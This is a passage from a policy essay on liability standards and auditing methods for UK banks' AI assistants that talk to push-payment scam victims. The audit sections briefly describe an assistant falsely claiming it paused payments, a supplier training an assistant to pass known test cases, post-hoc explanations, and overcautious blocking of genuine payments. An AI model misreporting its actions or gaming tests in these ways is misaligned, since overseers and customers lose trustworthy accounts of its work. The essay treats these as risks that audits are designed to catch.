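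Comparing an assistant's average results with those of human tellers can hide poor results for some customers. The law professor Ryan Abbott, who favours comparing software with people, accepts this limitation. He would still treat self-driving cars as safer if they hit more white cars but had fewer collisions in total. A bank's good average could hide poor protection for customers writing in a second language. Even if results were good for every group, saving 95 other people would not excuse a bank for ignoring one customer's explicit message about a safe account.

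Comparing an assistant with staff can also be misleading, because staff often talk to customers after software has flagged a payment, when the scammer may already have coached those customers. An assistant may talk to customers earlier, so it could look better simply because its customers were easier to help. Whoever audits the bank has to work out how to make such comparisons fair.

A results standard works best for the customer with the kitchen story. It is very hard to say whether an assistant was careless to miss one well-coached victim, but if it misses 90 such victims in 100 and staff miss 70, the bank clearly has a problem.

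### A higher standard, and the "reasonable computer"

Software can search the bank's call records in a second. It handles the five-hundredth customer of the day as carefully as the first, and it works at 3am. Holding it only to a teller's standard would let a bank leave those advantages unused.

Abbott takes this argument furthest. He was among the experts whom Lavy, Munden and colleagues consulted for the Taskforce's statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. He starts from American law, under which the maker of a defective product is liable even if it took care, whereas a person who does the same job is liable only for carelessness. This discourages companies from replacing people with software, even where the software is safer. His proposal has two stages:

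1. Once a maker proves that its software is safer than people on average, courts judge the software's actions as they would a reasonable person's.
2. Once using such software becomes practical, the "reasonable computer" replaces the reasonable person as the benchmark for software and people alike.

Under the later rule, a driver who hits a child would be liable if a self-driving car would have stopped in time, even if no human could have. A claimant would first have to show that automation was practicable. The driver would not be held to this standard if the software was unavailable or prohibitively expensive, or if there was an overriding reason, such as a regulation, to keep a human driver.

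The earlier stage would change little for a UK bank, because strict product liability doesn't normally apply to pure software. The later stage would reverse the human-teller standard by judging cashiers against the assistant. If the customer told a cashier about her kitchen, and the cashier missed that she had been on the phone for an hour when a good assistant would have noticed, the bank could be liable. The Taskforce takes a much narrower step in this direction. It thinks professionals could be negligent for not using AI when a competent colleague would have used it.

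This may seem unfair to a cashier who did her best. Abbott replies that the law already holds clumsy people to an ordinary standard, because their victims are hurt just as badly. The unfairness is even smaller at a bank, since the bank would normally pay rather than the cashier.

The complaint that nobody can define "higher" is harder to answer. When the government consulted on self-driving cars, respondents mostly described better-than-careful driving with the same behaviours they had used for careful driving, and the industry said it had no measurable standard to work towards. Banking also lacks evidence that assistants recognise coached customers better than trained staff do. Regulators could still ask more of assistants than of staff on particular tasks where the assistant's advantage is obvious. For example, an assistant that can check whether the bank phoned a customer should do so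 every time, even if a busy cashier might not.

### A lower standard with a compulsory hand-off

Others would require the assistant only to notice a possible scam, hold the payment, and bring in an employee who can phone the customer or call the police. This would also solve much of the legal problem, because the ordinary rules on employees' knowledge and carelessness apply once an employee has read the message.

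*Just Strict Liability* offers a moral reason for keeping people involved. It argues that when someone delegates care to a tool that cannot perceive, understand context or act as a human would, they have failed to give real care, even if delegating was reasonable. It proposes compensation without proof of fault, which is close to what the UK refund rules already provide.

The employee who oversees the assistant may become a scapegoat. According to an article in JOLT Digest, people who oversee AI can become a "liability sponge", blamed for defects in a system they could not realistically control. An employee who gets an alert every minute will eventually release a scam payment. The bank remains liable to the customer, but it may discipline the employee instead of fixing the assistant.

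The bank must also trade staff time against the number of victims it reaches. In the earlier invented example, 200 of a million payments are scams. If each hand-off takes ten minutes of staff time, handing off every payment the filter flags would take about 1,700 hours for 10,178 customers, of whom 180 are victims. Handing off only customers who mention something like a safe account would take about seven hours for 44 customers, but only four of the 200 victims would be among them, because most victims don't volunteer the story.

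A bank can improve on both by having the assistant question customers whose payments it has flagged, then hand off those whose answers still look wrong. This takes much of the skill that the lower standard was meant to make unnecessary. The skill matters because if the assistant never asks the customer with the kitchen story about the fitter, staff have no reason to look at her payment.

### A standard that depends on the task

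The human-teller standard is the best minimum. It protects a customer who has told the assistant everything, regardless of the bank's average results, and she can rely on it without seeing the bank's data. It is too low for tasks that software does better, such as checking records, and the bank should have to use its software's full abilities for those tasks. It is too high when the assistant cannot see or reach the customer, and the bank should have to provide a person in those cases.

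For the £8,000, the bank would therefore have to ensure that the assistant recognised the story as a cashier would, checked faster than a cashier could whether anyone from the bank had called, and brought in staff while the money stayed in her account. For the kitchen story, the assistant would have to ask good questions and use the data it had. If her answers were credible and nothing else looked wrong, releasing the payment would not be a breach. The regulator would still use overall results to find assistants that ask good questions but rarely stop a scam.

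### Would banks remove their assistants?

A demanding standard could backfire if banks responded by withdrawing their assistants. The government makes a similar argument for holding self-driving cars only to the standard of careful and competent driving, since a higher standard would delay their safety benefits. Abbott illustrates the harm from delay with a human driver and a computer driver that each cover 10 billion miles. If the human causes one death per 100 million miles and the computer one per billion, 110 people die. Making the computer ten times safer reduces the deaths to 101, but replacing the human with a second ordinary computer reduces them to 20.

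In banking, the alternative to an assistant is usually a payment screen. Suppose 1,000 customers are about to be scammed. Half use an assistant that stops 40% of scams, and half use a payment screen that stops 10%, so 250 people are saved. Improving the assistant to 50% would save 300, while giving everyone the existing assistant would save 400. If a strict rule led the bank to remove the assistant, only 100 would be saved. These rates are invented, and a real assistant could do worse than the screen if it made payments easier without recognising scams.

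A UK bank would not save much in refunds by removing its assistant, because it would still owe its share if the customer paid through the ordinary payment screen. Where liability depends on what the bank knew, regulators can judge all of the bank's protections together, so that it cannot reduce its obligations by choosing not to ask questions.

A bank is more likely to keep the assistant but narrow its job. The assistant might then answer any mention of a payment with "I can only help with general questions." But a mortgage adviser who heard about the safe account would not go back to discussing interest rates. The standard should apply to whatever the customer tells the assistant, even if the bank built it for another purpose.

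Blocking too many genuine payments is the more realistic danger. A lawful delay usually costs a bank far less than its share of a refund, so the bank has a financial reason to be too cautious. If the standard counted only missed scams, a bank could meet it by stopping every large payment to a new payee.

The law limits when a bank can delay or refuse a payment, and the Consumer Duty rules out unreasonable barriers. The human-teller standard also limits how often an assistant should hold up payments, because a competent cashier lets most customers pay for their kitchens. If a customer has answered every question sensibly and there is no other warning sign, but the assistant still holds up a genuine kitchen deposit, the bank should have to count that as a failure, as it would a missed scam.

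## How compliance could be audited

A bank can count missed scams and needless delays only if someone looks for both. FCA rules already require it to monitor customer outcomes, and it has to report figures on scam claims. This information might reveal a problem at the bank, but it won't show whether the assistant recognised the safe account story or whether that kept the £8,000 in the account. An auditor has to test the assistant and read its conversations to find that out.

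### What banks must already monitor

The FCA's *PRIN 2A.9 Monitoring of consumer outcomes* requires a bank to regularly monitor the outcomes that customers get from its products, communications and customer support. A chat with an assistant is both a communication and a form of support. The monitoring must enable the bank to identify any harm caused by its "acts or omissions", which would include an assistant ignoring the mention of a safe account and asking for the sort code. The bank must also check whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes than others, find the root causes of failures and act on them.

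The rule doesn't set a number of tests or a pass mark. A bank might rely on complaints and customer ratings, although the FCA expects banks, in its guidance, to look beyond complaints. Ratings would be misleading in a scam because a customer who trusts the scammer may give five stars to an assistant that set up her £8,000 payment in 20 seconds.

The results go to the bank's board. The FCA's *PRIN 2A.8 Governance and culture* requires the board, at least once a year, to approve a report on customer outcomes, confirm whether it is satisfied that the bank complies with the Consumer Duty, and agree how to fix any problems. The FCA can ask for the report and the data behind it, and its *Consumer Duty Board Reports* reviews the first reports from 180 firms. But a bank may update its assistant many times between annual reports, and an average for all customer support could hide a failure that affects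 a few dozen scam victims.

The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026) reviewed how firms monitor customer outcomes and included a survey of 56 of them. Some relied on lagging indicators, which change only after customers have suffered harm. Many could not clearly explain why their thresholds separated good outcomes from poor ones. One firm agreed improvements to its customer support, including live chat, but later evidence showed it was still passing customers from one agent to another.

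The review also praises a firm whose AI chatbot looks for keywords that suggest vulnerability and sends those customers to the right team. Over six months, the firm's average first response time fell from 22 hours to under two minutes, and its average resolution time fell from four days to under three hours. This is an improvement for ordinary queries, but two minutes can be too long for a scam victim. First response time also doesn't measure how long customers waited for someone who could stop a payment.

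### What senior managers have to show

Under the Senior Managers Regime, each named executive has a Statement of Responsibilities and must take "reasonable steps" to prevent rule breaches in the part of the bank it covers. If the assistant stops recognising safe account scams, the FCA should be able to use the statement to identify whom to question. The statement does not record how often the assistant fails, but a manager who has to prove she took reasonable steps has a strong personal reason to order tests and keep the results.

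Mills warns that when AI acts alone within limits, a manager may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control. Firms responding to his review wanted clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps, and he suggests that checks before and after launch could help managers take those steps.

Payment and e-money firms outside the regime have no such senior managers. The FCA still expects someone senior there to oversee compliance with the Duty, but the threat of personal sanctions is weaker.

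### What the figures on scam claims leave out

Sending firms report their APP scam claims to Pay.UK, which passes the data to the Payment Systems Regulator. The published figures cover the number of claims, how much money victims got back, how quickly firms decided claims and how many they rejected because the customer wasn't cautious enough. An unusual rise in claims at one bank could be the first sign that its assistant is failing.

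The figures do not show whether customers spoke to an assistant before paying, or what warnings they saw. They include only scams that customers reported and firms have finished investigating, and the regulator has no data from receiving firms to check them against. They omit customers who never realise they were scammed and those whose payments the bank stopped.

This data would be much more useful if it also included whether the customer discussed the payment with the bank before sending it, and if so, whether with software or staff. The regulator could then identify banks where many victims had talked to an AI assistant first, and ask to see those conversations.

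### Testing with scripted and simulated customers

An audit could have four parts, the first of which uses simulated customers. The auditor connects a copy of the assistant to dummy accounts and tries to make payments through it. Some simulated customers follow a fixed script, so the auditor can repeat the same test after an update. Others are played by language models, which can answer questions that the scriptwriter did not foresee. Each model gets a private brief that states what the customer believes, what the scammer has told her and what she will admit if the assistant asks.

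The cases should cover all eight types of APP scam. In some, the customer volunteers the true story, in others she tells it only if the assistant asks, and in others she repeats a cover story. Each scam case also needs a similar case in which the payment is genuine, because otherwise an assistant could pass by calling everything a scam.

| Scam | What the victim might volunteer | What the scammer might coach her to say | Genuine payment that looks similar |
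|---|---|---|---|
| Safe account | "Your fraud team told me to move my money." | It is for a new kitchen. | She is moving savings to her own account at another bank for a better rate. |
| Romance | "He needs £3,000 for a flight so that we can finally meet." | It is for a cousin. | She is buying a flight home for her husband, who works abroad. |
| Investment | "The trader is helping me on my screen." | It is for building work. | She is paying into a genuine investment platform for the first time. |
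| Invoice | "The builder emailed new bank details this morning." | She has phoned him to check them. | The builder has changed banks, and she really has phoned him. |

The 720 scam cases cover eight types and three levels of openness, with 30 versions of each combination. An equal number of genuine payments brings the total to 1,440.

Simulated customers may be too cooperative, like the victim in Ma and colleagues' artificial conversations. The auditor should check the simulations against real calls, for instance by asking fraud staff whether they can tell which transcripts are invented. If they can tell easily, the test was easier than dealing with real victims.

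The FCA's July review includes an early example of automated testing. One firm piloted an AI tool that predicts where its communications might confuse or mislead different groups of customers. The tool's predictions largely matched the results of earlier tests on people, but the firm compared only a handful of communications, none of them conversations about a payment in progress. The FCA suggests that smaller firms could use such tools alongside human review to check key communications.

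### Giving staff the same cases

In the second part of the audit, trained staff handle the same cases by chat. Their responses provide the evidence needed to apply the human-teller standard. This comparison is fairer than one based on real customers, because staff often meet those customers at a later stage of the scam.

Staff who know that a customer is invented will look harder for a scam. The bank should therefore mix test cases into their ordinary work, though it should tell staff that it runs these tests. The FCA's guidance lists this kind of mystery shopping as a way to monitor outcomes. The bank should not discipline anyone over the results, or staff will learn to treat every customer as a possible test and hold up genuine payments.

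Reviewers should mark the replies without knowing who wrote them, although an assistant's longer messages may reveal which replies it wrote. They need to agree in advance on what a good reply to each case should contain.

### Reading the conversations that came before scams

The third part of the audit uses real customers. Whenever a customer reports a scam, the auditor checks whether she talked to the assistant in the previous 30 days. A reviewer then decides what went wrong:

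- she gave no sign of a scam
- she gave a sign, and the assistant missed it
- the assistant noticed but sent a vague warning
- the warning was clear, but nobody held the payment
- the bank held the payment, and she persuaded staff to release it or paid through another firm.

These categories need different remedies. Retraining the model will not help if it detected the scam but its alert went to an inbox that nobody checks at weekends.

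The review cannot produce a success rate because the auditor sees only the losses that customers report. Suppose that 1,000 scam victims talk to an assistant, which persuades 600 to stop. Of the 400 who pay, 300 report it. The auditor finds 300 failures and no successes. If an improved assistant persuaded 800 victims, and 150 of the other 200 reported their losses, the auditor would find half as many failures but still no successes.

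The auditor should also read a random sample of conversations after which no one reported a scam. These may include scams the customer has not yet discovered and genuine payments the assistant held up for no good reason.

### Checking that the hold and the hand-off happened

An assistant can write "I have paused your payments" when no pause exists. The auditor therefore has to compare the chat with the records in the payment system and the staff system. If the assistant wrote that it alerted the fraud team at 2pm, the staff system should show the alert arriving at 2pm, and the payment system should show when the hold began and which payments it covered.

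Live drills can find faults that don't show up in the records. At 3am on a Sunday, a tester could mention the safe account to the assistant, close the chat and try to send the £8,000 through the ordinary payment screen. She could then try £7,500, or a different payee. The drill should also test whether staff can release a genuine payment quickly, and whether the bank ends each hold within the legal time limit.

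### Six measures

The auditor should define each measure before seeing any results, so that the bank cannot choose the definition that makes its assistant look best. The results in the table are invented.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scams recognised | Test scams that the assistant identified to the customer or staff before payment, divided by all test scams | 648 of 720, or 90% |
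| False alarms | Genuine test payments that it called a scam or held, divided by all genuine test payments | 36 of 720, or 5% |
| Valid warnings | Warnings that meet the PSR's criteria, divided by all warnings reviewed | 340 of 400, or 85% |
| Time to reach a person | Time from the customer's first telling remark to a reply from an employee who can stop payments | Half within 1 minute, but 10% wait 23 minutes |
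| Money lost after a disclosure | Money that reached scammers after a telling remark, divided by the money at risk when the customer made it | £48,000 of £320,000, or 15% |
| Differences for vulnerable customers | The gap between groups on each of the other measures | 85% of scams recognised, against 90% for other customers |

Under the first measure, a suspicion that appears only in the assistant's private reasoning counts as a miss.

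The false alarm rate has to be applied to a realistic mix of payments before anyone can judge its effect on real customers. In the test, the assistant raised 648 correct alarms and 36 false ones, so about 95% of its alarms were right. In the earlier invented example, a bank's filter flagged 180 scams and 9,998 genuine payments. If the assistant questioned all those customers and performed as it did in the test, it would raise 162 correct alarms and about 500 false ones, so about one alarm in four would be right. The true share would probably be higher, because most genuine payments look less suspicious than the ones the auditor invented.

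An average waiting time can hide the longest waits. If 90 customers wait one minute and ten wait 23 minutes, the average is only 3.2 minutes. The auditor should report the longest waits separately and include customers who gave up before anyone replied.

Money lost after a disclosure is the measure that comes closest to what matters for the customer with the £8,000. It should include money she sends later through another channel, if the bank can trace it. One very large loss could dominate the total, as a single $500,000 saving did in the BankSafe trial, so the auditor should also report how many customers lost money.

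### How many tests are enough

Suppose 300 test customers mention a safe account and the assistant recognises the scam every time. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If it missed 1% of such scams, it would have a 4.9% chance of recognising all 300 (0.99 to the power of 300). The auditor can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 1%. When there are no misses, dividing three by the number of tests gives approximately this upper limit. A single miss in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

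This works only if the tests are independent and resemble what customers write. If the auditor rewords one script 300 times, the result is weak evidence about any other version of the scam. A good overall result also proves little about each type of scam, because the 720 scam cases include only 90 of each. Even if the assistant missed none of those 90, the auditor could conclude only that its miss rate for that type is below about 3.3%.

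Auditing is also harder because a language model may reply differently each time it gets the same message. If the assistant fails on a message once in 20 attempts, a single test will miss the problem 95% of the time. The auditor would need to send the message 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. It makes sense to repeat the most important messages many times and the others only a few.

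Comparing two groups takes more tests than most people expect. Suppose that the assistant recognises 90% of scams and staff recognise 85%. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting that gap (the test's "power"), and accepts a 5% chance of finding a gap where none exists. Those two choices produce the 7.85 in this formula:

cases per group = 7.85 × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ 0.05² = 683

A larger gap is much easier to find. Telling 90% from 70% takes only about 60 cases per group.

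Giving the assistant and staff the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed, because some are hard for both. Suppose that both recognise 82% of the scams, only the assistant recognises another 8%, and only staff recognise another 3%. The assistant's rate is still 90% and the staff's 85%, but about 340 shared cases are then enough.

The FCA's July review describes a firm that combined all its vulnerable customers into one group because it had too few to divide further. Combining them could hide an assistant's poor handling of customers with dementia if it copes well with customers who have little money. By the same arithmetic as above, an auditor would need about 3,400 cases to compare each of the FCA's four causes of vulnerability with other customers. Few banks will have that many real conversations with confirmed scam victims, but they can simulate conversations by rewriting the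 same cases for customers who are bereaved, confused by technology or writing in a second language. People with those experiences should check that the rewritten cases are realistic.

### Scams that nobody can count

When an auditor tests the assistant with a scam she invented, she can score its response exactly because she knows the facts of the case. With real customers, she often cannot know whether there was a scam at all.

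Some victims never report the scam. Investment scams can take 18 months or more to come to light, so an audit in January 2027 would miss many of the scams discussed in chats from December 2026. The auditor can review the same sample of chats again after six months and after 18 months. She can also contact a random selection of customers who paid despite a warning and ask whether they received what they paid for.

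Scams that the assistant prevented are just as hard to count. If a customer cancels after a warning, she may have escaped a scammer or abandoned a genuine purchase. The bank can later ask her, or ask the receiving firm whether the account belonged to a criminal, but many cases will remain uncertain.

A randomised trial avoids the need to classify each case. The bank shows some customers one version of a tailored warning and others another, then compares how many in each group later report a loss. Both versions must meet the regulator's criteria, since it would be wrong to give anyone a warning that the bank expects to fail. If 1% of flagged customers lost money after the first warning and 0.8% after the second, the bank would need about 35,000 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The filter in the earlier example flags about 10,000 of every million payments,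 so the bank would have to screen nearly seven million payments. Only a large bank, or several smaller ones working together, could run the trial in a reasonable time.

### Keeping up with model updates

An assistant that recognised 300 "safe account" stories in October may miss some of them in November if an update has changed it. Mills wants further testing and controls that detect when a system moves outside its expected limits.

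Repeating the whole audit after every change would be impractical. The bank could run the 300 explicit safe account cases before each update goes live and block any version that misses one. It could run all 1,440 cases every three months and whenever the underlying model changes. Between tests, it could watch for sudden shifts, such as the assistant's alarms falling by half from one week to the next.

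The auditor should keep some test cases secret and replace them regularly. A supplier that sees them can train the assistant to pass them without making it better at recognising new scams.

A bank that buys its assistant needs the supplier's help to audit it. The FCA's guidance makes the bank responsible for getting the data it needs to monitor outcomes, so the contract should give the bank access to transcripts, notice of updates and the right to run its own tests. MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reports that, after working with about 140 firms in 2025, the FCA said it was a "challenge" for them to assess whether suppliers' use of AI fitted their own approach to risk. The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers in its October examples, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*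 (2026).

### The privacy of the chats

Customers tell assistants about illness, debt and bereavement, and may not expect a stranger to read these conversations. The Duty's monitoring rules do not override data protection law. The FCA says a firm needs both a lawful basis and a separate legal condition to use sensitive data, such as health information.

Removing names and account numbers from transcripts protects customers without weakening the audit much, but removing every personal detail would delete evidence the audit needs. If software deletes "my husband always dealt with the bank, but he died in September", the reviewer can no longer see that the assistant overlooked a sign of vulnerability. It would be better to replace the sentence with a label such as "recent bereavement, customer unused to banking" and let a few authorised reviewers see the original if they need it.

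Comparing groups raises a similar problem, because the bank may not know a customer's ethnicity or first language. The FCA does not require firms to collect new data of this kind. It suggests working with consumer organisations or, in some circumstances, using names and postcodes as a rough guide to ethnicity. Simulated customers are safer here because the auditor chooses their characteristics and no real person's private information is involved.

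### Who should do the marking

A bank that writes and marks its assistant's tests, then reports the results to its own board, has reasons to be lenient. Its internal auditors are more independent than the team that built the assistant, but they still work for the bank. An outside auditor helps only if they can choose the test cases and see the raw results. Otherwise, the bank could hire an auditor just to confirm that the assistant scored well on an easy test the bank wrote.

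Mills recommended that the FCA be able to assess AI models itself, because it may need to understand how they behave without relying on firms' or suppliers' assessments. He does not want this to become a certification scheme. The FCA could still keep a secret set of scam cases, run them on several banks' assistants and publish the range of results, because this would not require it to approve any assistant before launch.

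The FCA already helps firms test AI through two schemes. The Supercharged Sandbox offers computing power, data and AI tools to firms that are still experimenting, according to the FCA and FOW. AI Live Testing, described in the FCA's *FS25/5* (2025), supports firms that are ready to try a system in real conditions. Advai, a UK company specialising in automated AI testing, provides independent technical evidence.

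NatWest, Monzo and Santander were in the first live testing group, which started in late 2025. *FCA to assess good and bad use of AI* (Tuahene, 2026) reports that Barclays joined the second. *FCA announces second cohort for AI live testing* (Professional Paraplanner, 2026) lists payments by AI agents, detecting money laundering and checking customers' identities among the second group's projects, but not conversations with scam victims. Testing ends in December 2026, and the FCA (2026) plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, which would be a good place to set out a shared method for testing assistants on scams.

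The schemes are voluntary, so they are more likely to attract careful banks than careless ones. The FCA has to find the careless banks through supervision. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect the FCA to act on AI failings it has detected at more than 200 firms. The FCA can also require a review by an outside expert under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which would be appropriate if a bank's own results look implausibly good.

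### A record of the £8,000 conversation

All four parts of the audit depend on good records. The FCA does not prescribe a format and lets firms decide what to keep under its general record-keeping rules. The table proposes a record for the £8,000. It uses the same date as the earlier timeline and assumes the assistant works well.

| When | What the bank records | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
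| Thursday 10 December, 2.00pm | The customer's message about the fraud team and the safe account, word for word | Whether a competent employee would have recognised the scam |
| Seconds later | The version of the model and its instructions, the estimated chance of a scam, and the information it used | Whether other customers got the same treatment, and whether an update changed it |
| Seconds later | The full warning, and confirmation that it appeared on her screen | Whether it meets the PSR's criteria |
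| Seconds later | The result of the search for any call to her from bank staff | Whether the assistant told her the truth about the call |
| Seconds later | When the assistant sent the alert, when the staff system received it, and when the block on her payments began | Whether the protection was real and covered her whole account |
| 2.03pm | The name of the employee who joined, and everything that the two of them wrote | How long she waited, and whether she had to repeat her story |
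| 2.05pm | Her attempt to confirm the payment, the bank's grounds for holding it, and the notice it sent her | Whether the hold was lawful |
| By Wednesday 16 December | The decision to pay or refuse, who made it and why | Whether the bank met the deadline and explained itself |
| Six and 18 months later | Any scam report, further payment or complaint | Whether she kept her money |

The record should keep the assistant's estimate of the scam risk separate from its explanation. A model can produce a convincing reason for a decision after making it, so the auditor should give the explanation less weight than what the customer wrote, what the assistant replied and what happened to the payment.

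Staff should be able to add to the record but not change it. If an employee later decides that the warning was too weak, she can attach a note, but the original stays as the customer saw it. The bank should keep the whole record for at least the 13 months in which the customer can claim a refund, and longer if the customer complains. It should also keep records of conversations the assistant didn't flag, because otherwise it will have no record of the scams the assistant missed.
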